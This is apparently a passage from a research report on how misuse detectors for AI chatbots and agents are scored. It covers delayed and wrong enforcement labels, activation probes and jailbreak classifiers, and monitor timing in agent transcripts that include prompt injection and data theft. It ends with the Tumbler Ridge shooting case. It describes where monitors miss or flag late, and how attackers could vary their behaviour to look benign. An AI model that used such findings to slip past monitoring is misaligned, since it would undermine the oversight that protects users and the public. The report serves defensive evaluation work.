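The process usually starts with an automatic flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the tools used for this as classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users and outsiders can also report content. Staff may review what is flagged, and the company may then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. If the user appeals successfully, the company reverses its action. In an EU filing, OpenAI says that human investigators also search for certain kinds of abuse, such as scams, without waiting for a report.

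Anthropic works in a similar way. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are versions of its chatbot Claude, each of which checks for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. The company also acts against whole accounts. For business customers who connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the entire account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

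One account can therefore collect several labels with different dates, such as a flag within seconds, a reviewer's verdict, a ban and perhaps a successful appeal. The type of violation recorded can also change. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one reported, or none.

Bans are the easiest of these labels to count, but they are a poor record of misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The totals don't show whether misuse grew or enforcement became stricter. Some bans are also unrelated to harmful requests, because Anthropic bans accounts created in countries it doesn't serve. A classifier trained to treat every banned account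 as harmful would partly learn to recognise where users live.

Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and 42,000 succeeded. That is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, since many wrongly banned users may never appeal. Appeals also don't correct cases where the company failed to ban an abusive account.

### A simulated provider with three sets of labels

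Lee used simulation because there seemed to be no public dataset of labelled misuse. Providers have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much misuse they had failed to stop and show attackers which patterns the detectors flag.

The simulator generates *sessions*, each a period of activity by one user. It first draws a type of attack, a type of attacker and a level of skill, and then creates the accounts that carry out the campaign. There are eight types of attack on the level of the account:

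- distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers
- jailbreaks
- bot farms
- harmful uses such as extortion and malware
- denial of service, or flooding the provider with requests
- use of stolen credentials
- extraction of private data or hidden instructions
- misuse of AI agents

A distillation campaign uses about 12 accounts on average. For the first week or two, the accounts behave like ordinary casual users. They then probe the model and harvest its answers, typically for about a month. When the provider suspends some of the accounts, a skilled attacker moves their work to the remaining ones. The campaign ends when it has covered 80% of the knowledge it targets or lost 70% of its accounts.

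Every session has an *oracle label*, which is always correct because it comes from the simulator's record of who the attackers are. Some sessions also have an *investigated label*, a correct verdict that an analyst typically reaches 14 to 90 days later. The delay depends on the type of attack. Analysts identify denial of service in under a day, but they only ever identify 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of about 90 days.

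The third set is *operational labels*, which come from the provider's own enforcement, such as suspensions. They have the same delays as investigated labels and also contain errors. Some harmless accounts are labeled as attackers, some attackers are missed, and others are labeled with the wrong type of attack. Lee applied each error to all of an account's sessions, because a reviewer who misjudges an account usually misjudges its whole history.

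The detector is a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs include the number and timing of requests, scores from other safety models, and signs that accounts share devices or internet addresses. Many of these inputs summarize the account's previous seven days. Lee trained the detector on operational labels alone and tested it on later sessions from different accounts.

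### One detector, three scores

Lee's main measure is the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). As the detector's threshold falls, it flags more sessions, so recall rises and precision usually drops. The area is

AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall), for recall from 0 to 1.

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of sessions that are harmful.

The area under the precision-recall curve can change a lot when the labels change, even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a detector ranks four sessions A, B, C, D, and the records list A and C as harmful. Flagging A alone finds half the harmful sessions with a precision of 1. Finding the other half requires flagging A, B and C, which lowers the precision to 2/3. Averaging the precision at these two points gives an area of about 0.83. If investigators later discover that B was harmful too, the same ranking has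 an area of 1.

Lee marked the detector against each set of labels:

| Marked against | Share of sessions labelled harmful | AUPRC | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 0.842 | 38% |
| Investigated labels | 0.70% | 0.609 | 0.994 | 80% |
| Oracle labels | 3.22% | 0.993 | 0.997 | 99% |

Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the operational labels, and that a provider relying on such labels may badly underestimate its detector. This is clearly right within the simulation, because the detector learned a general pattern from flawed examples and was then scored as wrong wherever it disagreed with an incorrect label.

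The middle row only partly separates delay from error. Investigated labels are late but never wrong. However, they cover just 0.70% of sessions, while 3.22% are harmful, so more than three quarters of the harmful sessions count as harmless. A detector that ranked every harmful session first but couldn't predict which ones investigators would confirm would have an AUPRC of about 0.22, because only about 22% of its correct flags would count as correct. Lee's detector scored 0.609, presumably because the attacks that investigators confirm tend to be the ones it ranks highest.

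Most of the drop from 0.993 to 0.609 therefore probably comes from labels that never arrive. Waiting longer wouldn't produce labels for the 90% of distillation sessions that nobody ever identifies. Lee also excluded sessions after day 320 of the simulation to limit the number whose labels were still pending.

Operational labels also seem to mark some harmless accounts as harmful. Missing labels barely affect AUC here, as the results with investigated labels show, but AUC falls to 0.842 against operational labels. If the detector ranks wrongly accused accounts no higher than other harmless ones, a rough calculation from that AUC suggests that about three in ten of the "harmful" operational labels are false. The drop in AUPRC from 0.609 to 0.313 doesn't isolate the effect of these errors, because operational labels also mark about twice as many sessions as harmful, and AUPRC depends on that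 share.

### What better training labels could add

Lee didn't train a second detector on better labels, so the simulation doesn't measure look-ahead inflation directly, but the oracle score puts an upper bound on it. AUPRC can't exceed 1, so perfect training labels could have added at most 0.007. They could have raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by at most 0.7 points. In comparison, hindsight raised the recall of Miller and colleagues' malware detector by 19 points at a stricter false positive rate.

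The pattern of label errors may explain much of the difference. Early antivirus verdicts tend to miss the best-disguised malware, but in Lee's simulation the chance of a missed or late label depends on the type of attack, not on how well the account is disguised. Two distillation accounts have the same chance of discovery even if one imitates an ordinary user far better. The detector can then learn from the correctly labelled accounts to recognise the others.

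The operational labels may also contain some hindsight. Lee put the sessions in time order but describes no step that removes labels which arrived after the training period. When the simulated provider confirms a distillation account, it relabels all the account's earlier sessions. Lee argues that this leaks nothing, because such an account was malicious from its first day. That justifies evaluating old decisions with the new labels, but not training on those labels before the date of confirmation. Look-ahead bias could therefore have inflated the 0.993. The dataset is public and the simulator gives labels an arrival day, so another researcher could probably check this by training only on labels that had arrived by the end of the training period.

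Lee treats jailbreaks differently, because someone testing a model's limits may at first look like a curious researcher. The provider labels only the session that led to a suspension or, if the account stays active, the sessions after the label arrives, which keeps later knowledge out of training. But if the classifier is then scored against investigated or operational labels, an early, correct warning about such an account counts as a false alarm, as it did in the vulnerability tests that limited both sets of labels.

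The limit of 0.007 also applies only to separating harmful sessions from harmless ones. The detector was much worse at naming the type of attack, which a provider needs to know to send the case to the right team. When it chose the most probable class, its F1 score averaged 0.295 across the nine classes (eight attacks and harmless use). It almost never chose distillation or jailbreak, because harmless use was much more common. Separate thresholds for each class, with a very high one for "harmless", raised the average to 0.489. The score for jailbreaks rose from 0.01 to 0.83, but no method that Lee tried scored above 0.04 for misuse of AI agents.

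Lee blames the weakest results on too few examples or uninformative inputs. Wrong training labels could be another cause, since operational labels sometimes name the wrong attack. Because these scores are low, late labels could raise them a lot, so a backtest of attack types could show much more look-ahead inflation than a backtest of simple detection.

### Whether real attackers are as easy to find

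The high oracle score depends on attackers behaving as they do in the simulation. The gap between requests varies by about 8 seconds for a simulated distillation account and 45 seconds for a heavy but honest user. The distillation account also does 95% of its work through the software interface, compared with 25% for the honest user. A real attacker could add random pauses. Lee excluded inputs that would nearly reveal the label, but the detector still relied most on request volume, the breadth of topics covered and signs of shared infrastructure, all of which the simulator sets differently for attackers. Lee calls the oracle results an optimistic ceiling and leaves open how circular they are.

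Synthetic data can also help a detector in less obvious ways. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts that included some written by a Mistral model. A small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than the other systems. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. They suspect that it had been responding to the style of a related model. A simulator that also determines how every attacker behaves could have a much larger effect.

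A real provider has no oracle labels either, so it can't tell from a score of 0.313 alone whether its detector is bad or is excellent but measured against poor labels. The random reviews that Prati and de Faria describe could help it find out.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a similar check by the developers of a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without seeing the outputs of the safety classifier or an AI judge. They looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The study reports an upper limit on the rate of missed cases, using the rule that if a sample of n contains none, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%.

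Even a limit of 0.5% would allow 100 missed cases in the 20,000 conversations. Rarer kinds of misuse require much larger random reviews. A provider would need to review 30,000 conversations and find no missed cases to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. Its investigators would also need to be able to recognise the misuse from the conversation, which is harder for a well-disguised cyberattack than for a mention of suicide.

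Outside the random sample, the number of labeled conversations depended on how much the clinicians could read. In September, they reviewed a conversation if the AI judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. By December, the judge had to flag it in at least three, because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could review. An evaluator who later compared the two months using only these routine verdicts would be comparing conversations selected under different rules.

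### What providers have published

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn wrote in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) that they had no access to the monitoring systems the main AI companies use in-house, and that no public, general evaluation of those systems existed. Their benchmark, BELLS, tested commercial and open classifiers on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4 first sorted the plain prompts, and two safety experts then had to agree on each one listed as harmful or borderline. General models asked only whether a prompt was harmful did better overall than the specialised products. GPT-4 came first, detecting 87% of plain harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

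The 2026 successor, BELLS-O, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised classifiers now match general models on plain requests, and one detected 94.9% of harmful requests while flagging almost no harmless ones. Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues still could not include Anthropic's in-house classifiers, because outsiders can't install them in their own systems. The benchmark contains no real traffic, and the researchers left borderline requests out of the main set. Its labels are therefore unlikely to change later, so they work well for comparing products but can't be used to study late labels.

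The companies have published more results since BELLS appeared, though not the missing comparison. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of its jailbreak defence raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage, which uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough second stage.

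The 0.05% flag rate means false alarms are rare, since they can't exceed the total number of flags. It doesn't measure how much harm the system missed, because that would require labels for the traffic it let through. Cunningham and colleagues instead measured resistance to attack by paying people to try to break the system, and government institutes also tested versions of it. These tests show whether a skilled attacker can get through, but they produce no late labels for real accounts.

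Google has also added misuse detectors to its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs.

The company Reflection AI comes closest to reporting recall on real use. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on 6,282 conversations, of which 3,277 came from deployment and the rest from simulated attacks and outside suppliers. They divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action by the AI. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and raised at least one false alarm in 5.4% of harmless conversations. It performed worse on deployment data than on the simulated attacks.

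An AI judge labelled the chunks afterwards. For each one, it worked through a series of policy questions, using the conversation up to that point. If the verdict depended on how an uncertain question was answered, the chunk stayed unlabelled and didn't count towards the score. Leaving out these chunks probably made the test easier.

More importantly for late labels, the judge had no information about what happened after the conversation. It would probably have labelled the script that listed outdated mail servers harmless, even months after the break-ins. In that respect its verdicts are like early labels, whenever they were made. The probe was also trained on the same judge's verdicts, so the 93.1% mainly measures how well it reproduces them. Judges of this kind can err consistently in one direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026)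 cites work in which some models labelled too little text as abusive and others, trained to be cautious, labelled too much. If one judge supplied both the training and test labels, copying such a bias would raise the probe's score.

Alfano and colleagues don't give dates for their labels, and Anthropic's figures for live traffic don't use labels. Companies now publish some results for their in-house systems, so the 2025 complaint is partly out of date. But outsiders still can't check those results on real traffic, and no provider appears to have published a comparison of the same detector trained on the labels available at the time and on later labels.

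European law may lead companies to publish more figures. The EU's reporting templates for online platforms require indicators of how accurate automated moderation is, as Creatives Unite explains in *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest level of its platform rules, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). An accuracy figure could still mislead if it covers only the decisions that a company reviewed or a user contested, because it would leave out the accounts that no one flagged.

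## Alarms that come after the event: sepsis prediction and misuse monitoring

A classifier can raise an alarm at many points during a hospital stay or a long conversation. Evaluators often give the whole case a single label and count a detection if an alarm came at any point, which may be called *whole-case scoring*. Suppose an AI agent sends stolen files to an attacker at message 40 of a conversation, and a monitor raises its first alarm at message 60. Whole-case scoring counts this as a detection, although the alarm came too late to stop the theft. *In-time scoring* counts an alarm only if it comes by a deadline, here message 40.

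This error can make the score misleading in a similar way to look-ahead bias, because a classifier may seem to predict harm when it partly detects harm that has already happened. The error isn't look-ahead bias in the strict sense, since the monitor used only the first 60 messages for its alarm and so would pass Fonseca's test.

If t* is the time of the first alarm (infinite if there is none) and d is the deadline, then

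whole-case recall = P(t* < ∞ | harmful)

in-time recall = P(t* ≤ d | harmful).

The difference between them is the share of harmful cases in which the first alarm came too late.

### Sepsis alerts before and after a doctor acts

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. The company Epic makes medical-record software that serves 54% of American patients, according to a statement by its chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

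*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The study gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off, and did this for three different cut-offs. The most lenient was the patient's discharge. A stricter one was the moment the patient met the official criteria for sepsis. The strictest also excluded any score after an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since such an order suggests that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

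| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC is the same as AUC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Sensitivity is another name for recall, measured here at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

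Of every 100 patients with sepsis, 79 got an alert at some point, but only 20 got one before a doctor had acted. The precision of the early alerts was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a patient with an early alert was hardly more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient.

The middle row leaves out every prediction made after the patient met the criteria, but it still isn't a fair test of early warning, because doctors often act before then. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria. The median order for antibiotics came 55 minutes before, and the median order for a blood culture came 46 minutes before.

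A doctor's order can raise the risk score before any test result comes back. Suppose a doctor finds a patient confused and breathing fast, suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the score may rise because the doctor is worried, and the hospital's system then sends an alert about a danger the doctor has already noticed. The "sent to senior review" field in an account database likewise records what a person already suspects.

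The way Epic built the model may have strengthened this effect. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when clinicians will intervene. It can't learn much from sepsis that clinicians missed, because those patients have no intervention to mark the onset.

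Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids and 0.53 for those made before an order for a blood culture. They suggest that doctors order blood cultures when sepsis is strongly suspected. For predictions made before the first diagnostic order (lactate or blood culture), AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids. But diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier in a stay, when sepsis is harder to predict from any data.

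### Missing data as another explanation

An earlier cut-off removes the doctor's orders, but it also gives the model less information about the patient, and that alone might explain why the model did worse. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders in their records at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria.

To check this, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, so a lack of data doesn't seem to explain the whole fall. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew, which suggests that a lack of data explains some of the fall.

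They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If any model would lose 0.09 when limited to earlier data, the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's fall would come from its dependence on doctors' actions. This estimate is rough, because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores may also reflect somebody's concern, but it suggests that reliance on doctors accounts for the smaller part of the Epic model's fall between the last two rows of the table.

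The scoring method may also have lowered the last result. An AUROC of 0.47 means that patients with sepsis tended to have slightly lower scores than the others, whereas a useless model would be expected to get about 0.5. Each stay's score is its highest prediction, which tends to rise with the number of predictions. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the evaluation kept all the predictions for patients without sepsis, they had far more chances to get a high score.

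*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the Epic model have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and notes that many studies score whole patients instead of individual predictions. Differences in which predictions the studies counted may explain some of that range.

### Epic's reply

In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use. They had found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and that patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without greater use of antibiotics.

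The 40 minutes may come from a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the group with a sepsis warning and 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the following four weeks, patients in the first group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 in the other. But the hospital combined the warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so the trial doesn't show how much the prediction contributed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the Epic model didn't shorten the time to antibiotics.

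A model that fails the strictest test could still speed up treatment. A doctor may order a blood culture but give antibiotics only after an alert. Under Kamran and colleagues' strictest cut-off, that alert is too late because the doctor already suspected an infection, even though it came before the antibiotics. The right deadline therefore depends on the alert's purpose. An alert meant to reveal unsuspected sepsis has to come before the first order, while one meant to speed up treatment only has to come before the treatment.

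The University of Michigan study used the older version of Epic's model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own data. That version's inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with low precision and many alerts. Those AUCs are evidence of early warning only if they exclude predictions made after treatment had begun.

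### Labels on parts of a conversation

Misuse monitors have the same timing problem as sepsis models. A user may spend an hour on ordinary programming before asking for help with an attack, and the chatbot may then refuse. If an evaluator labels the whole conversation harmful, an alarm during either the programming or the refusal counts as a success.

When Alfano and colleagues tested a probe for cyber misuse, they avoided this by separately labelling each chunk of a conversation, such as a request or an action. The AI judge that assigned the labels could mark a request harmful and the refusal after it harmless. It could also put a harmful action and the reasoning that led to it in one chunk, so that an alarm during the reasoning counted as correct.

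The researchers compared the probe with three general language models that read the text of each chunk and its context. They set every monitor's thresholds on separate validation data, aiming to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 90.7% | 60.6% |
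| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 52.0% |

Kimi K3 was almost as good as the probe on whole conversations, but it missed more than a quarter of the harmful chunks. A long misuse conversation contains many harmful chunks, and a monitor that flags just one is counted as having caught the conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on the same judge's labels. The probe also flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3.

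Alfano and colleagues also tested whether the type of training label matters by training pairs of probes with the same design, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label for the whole conversation. They compared the probes by partial AUC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at detecting harmful requests, and the one trained on whole-conversation labels scored 0.641. For harmful replies and actions by the AI, the scores were 0.863 and 0.614.

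Yet the probe trained on whole conversations was slightly better at identifying harmful *conversations*, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the whole-conversation score would have chosen the probe that was much worse at locating harm.

### Before, within or after the first harmful passage

The chunk labels also show when the probe first raised an alarm. Alfano and colleagues took the first chunk in each harmful conversation that the judge had labelled harmful, whether it was a request by the user or something the AI did. They then checked where the first alarm fell relative to that chunk, at the same 5% setting:

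| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The first three rows add up to the whole-conversation recall of 94%. If an alarm has to come by the end of the first harmful chunk, recall is 66%. This deadline is strict because the first harmful chunk is often only the beginning of the harm. The study doesn't report how much harm was still to come when the 795 late alarms went off. If the first harmful chunk was a request, an alarm during the AI's reply would count as late even if it stopped the reply.

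Another of their tests used a more practical deadline. An automated attacker made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from the AI model that the probe monitors, and 1,282 succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful attempts, the probe raised an alarm before the final answer began in 1,171 and during the answer in another 24. Recall was 91% before the answer began and 93% by its end, so timing made little difference. However, the attacker had no feedback from the probe, and these figures apply only to recorded attacks.

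The 279 early alarms are hard to interpret because the judge may have missed some harm. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labeled harmless, compared with only 0.8% of the chunks in conversations that were harmless throughout. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks from the first group, and many seemed harmful. Some early alarms may therefore have been on time. Likewise, some alarms that seemed on time may have come after harm that the judge missed.

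### The harm window

An alarm can also come too early to be useful. A monitor that flags every conversation at its first message is never late, but it would stop all legitimate work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore sets both an earliest and a latest point for a useful alarm.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents that use tools such as email and file access. In one group, the user pursues a harmful goal through a series of smaller requests. In another, the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output (prompt injection). In both groups, the researchers look for harm in the agent's actions, because a request causes no damage until the agent acts on it.

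The *harm window* runs from E, the first message in which the agent commits to something concretely harmful, to X, the tool call where it begins to carry out the final harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen financial data to an outsider at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first alarm at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

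A monitor gives each message it reads a suspicion score, and the first alarm t* is the first message whose score reaches the threshold. Whole-case recall then splits into three parts:

recall = P(t* < E) + P(E ≤ t* ≤ X) + P(X < t* < ∞),

where all the probabilities are for harmful transcripts. Pramod and colleagues call the middle term *interval credit*. For harmless transcripts, any alarm counts as a false positive.

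A stricter threshold can raise interval credit. If a monitor goes off too early, a higher threshold may delay its first alarm until the window has opened. Pramod and colleagues' main results use the best threshold for each monitor on the test transcripts, among those that flag no more than 10% of the harmless ones. Finding that threshold requires the timing labels of the test cases, which nobody has when deploying a monitor.

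They therefore repeated the test with a threshold fixed in advance. They set aside 58 harmless transcripts, chose the threshold that about 10% of these reached, and applied it to 1,059 harmful transcripts and 525 other harmless ones. The results below are for transcripts with a series of smaller requests. All four monitors use the language model Gemma 4, each with different instructions.

| What the monitor does | Early | In the window | Late | Never |
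|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges them | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Judges the agent's latest message in context | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Judges the intent of all the requests so far | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |

Whole-case recall ranges from 78% to 96%, but each monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in at most 38% of the harmful transcripts. The monitor that sees only a single message has the lowest recall but ranks second on timing, ahead of the monitor with the highest recall, which judges each message in context and ranks third.

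Choosing the threshold on the test cases would have hidden much of this. The monitor that judges messages in context had an interval credit of 43% with its best threshold and 21% with the one fixed in advance. When the researchers repeated the split 500 times, using the best threshold overstated interval credit by an average of 12 percentage points but hardly changed recall. The fixed threshold is also imprecise because there were only 58 harmless transcripts. It was meant to flag 10% of the other harmless transcripts, but flagged between 1% and 13% across the monitors tested, including versions that use another language model.

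Timing was much less of a problem for prompt injection. The monitor that judges the agent's messages in context raised its first alarm inside the window in 94% of harmful transcripts, though the window is usually only two messages long. A monitor that judges the intent of the whole conversation did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. The harmless transcripts contain the same kind of malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to look at the agent's behaviour to distinguish them from the harmful ones.

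### Whether an early alarm is a mistake

Almost all the mistimed alarms in the benchmark were early, whereas in Alfano and colleagues' test, late alarms were nearly three times as common as early ones. Part of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Alfano and colleagues count an alarm as late if it comes after the first harmful chunk, even if worse follows, but the benchmark's harm window stays open until the agent carries out the final goal. They also count an alarm on a harmful request as on time, while the benchmark counts an alarm on the user's request as early if the agent's first harmful message comes next.

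This rule partly explains the poor result of the monitor that judges all requests so far. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's own messages, its interval credit rose from 4% to 16%. A provider would probably want an alarm one message before the agent does harm, so the benchmark scores such cases harshly.

Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 alarms that came more than one message early. In 18 of them, the agent was preparing for something harmful, for example by drafting a fraudulent message that it hadn't yet sent. In two, the agent was already doing harm, and the label was a few steps late. The remaining alarm was unjustified. The researchers therefore treat interval credit as a lower limit on how much harm the monitors detect.

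But an alarm about preparation is a false alarm if the agent would have refused to go further. To measure this, the researchers copied the beginnings of 548 harmful transcripts and replaced the first harmful step with a refusal. With most language models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, far above the 10% of harmless conversations that the test allowed. The monitor that judges the intent of all requests flagged 95% of the copies when it used Gemma 4, and it often gave the refusal itself a very high score.

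The timing labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, read the completed transcripts and marked where harm began, without being told the attacker's goal. On 40 transcripts, a model from another company chose the same message 27 times. These are late labels, but the researchers used them only to score the monitors. A larger concern is that one Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools. Real agents might move from preparation to harm at a different pace, which would change how often an alarm comes early or late.

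### When a late alarm still has value

A monitor that is supposed to block an action has failed if its alarm comes after the action. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can get back once it has left. But providers also use alarms to decide whether to ban an account, and an alarm for that purpose only has to come before the user's next harmful conversation.

Suppose a user plans ten harmful conversations, and the monitor raises its first alarm just after the third ends. The alarm prevents none of the harm in the first three, but a prompt ban could prevent the other seven. Whole-account scoring would record one success, and in-time scoring of the third conversation would record one failure. A more useful measure would be the share of harmful activity still to come when the provider acted. Botacin and Gomes's exposure measure for malware is similar.

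When the response to misuse is a ban, the 795 late alarms in Alfano and colleagues' test could be as useful as the on-time ones, so the 94% recall for whole conversations is the more relevant figure. An alarm can also lead the provider to warn a victim or to start an investigation that takes weeks to confirm the misuse. The confirmed case can then help train later versions of the classifier.

The false positive rate also rises when the decision concerns an account rather than a single conversation. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of the deliberately difficult harmless conversations in their main test and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. If false alarms were independent, a user with 20 harmless conversations would have about a 67% chance of at least one false alarm at the first rate and an 11% chance at the second. A single late alarm may therefore justify reviewing an account,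 but it is weak evidence for banning one.

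## The Tumbler Ridge account: judging a past decision by its outcome

After a classifier flags an account, people still have to decide how dangerous the user is and what to do. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. A federal court in California is now considering whether OpenAI is liable. The case shows how knowing the outcome can distort how people judge an earlier decision, even if that decision used no later information. A single account can't show how well a classifier works.

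### What OpenAI knew and when

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence sixteen days after the shooting. An automated system detected the ChatGPT account linked to the shooter, and human reviewers found that the user had broken the usage policy. The company banned the account in June 2025. The reviewers also considered whether to refer the account to the police, but O'Leary writes that "based on what we could see at that time" the company found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rule for referrals required. Days before the letter, the company had confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

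The user then continued on a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then passed the account to the police. It is still unknown whether the second account ever triggered a flag for violence. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, reports that the journalist Mark Follman, who reviewed large parts of both accounts for *Mother Jones*, asked OpenAI this and got no answer.

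The attacker killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that the company had not alerted them earlier.

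### What the two sides dispute

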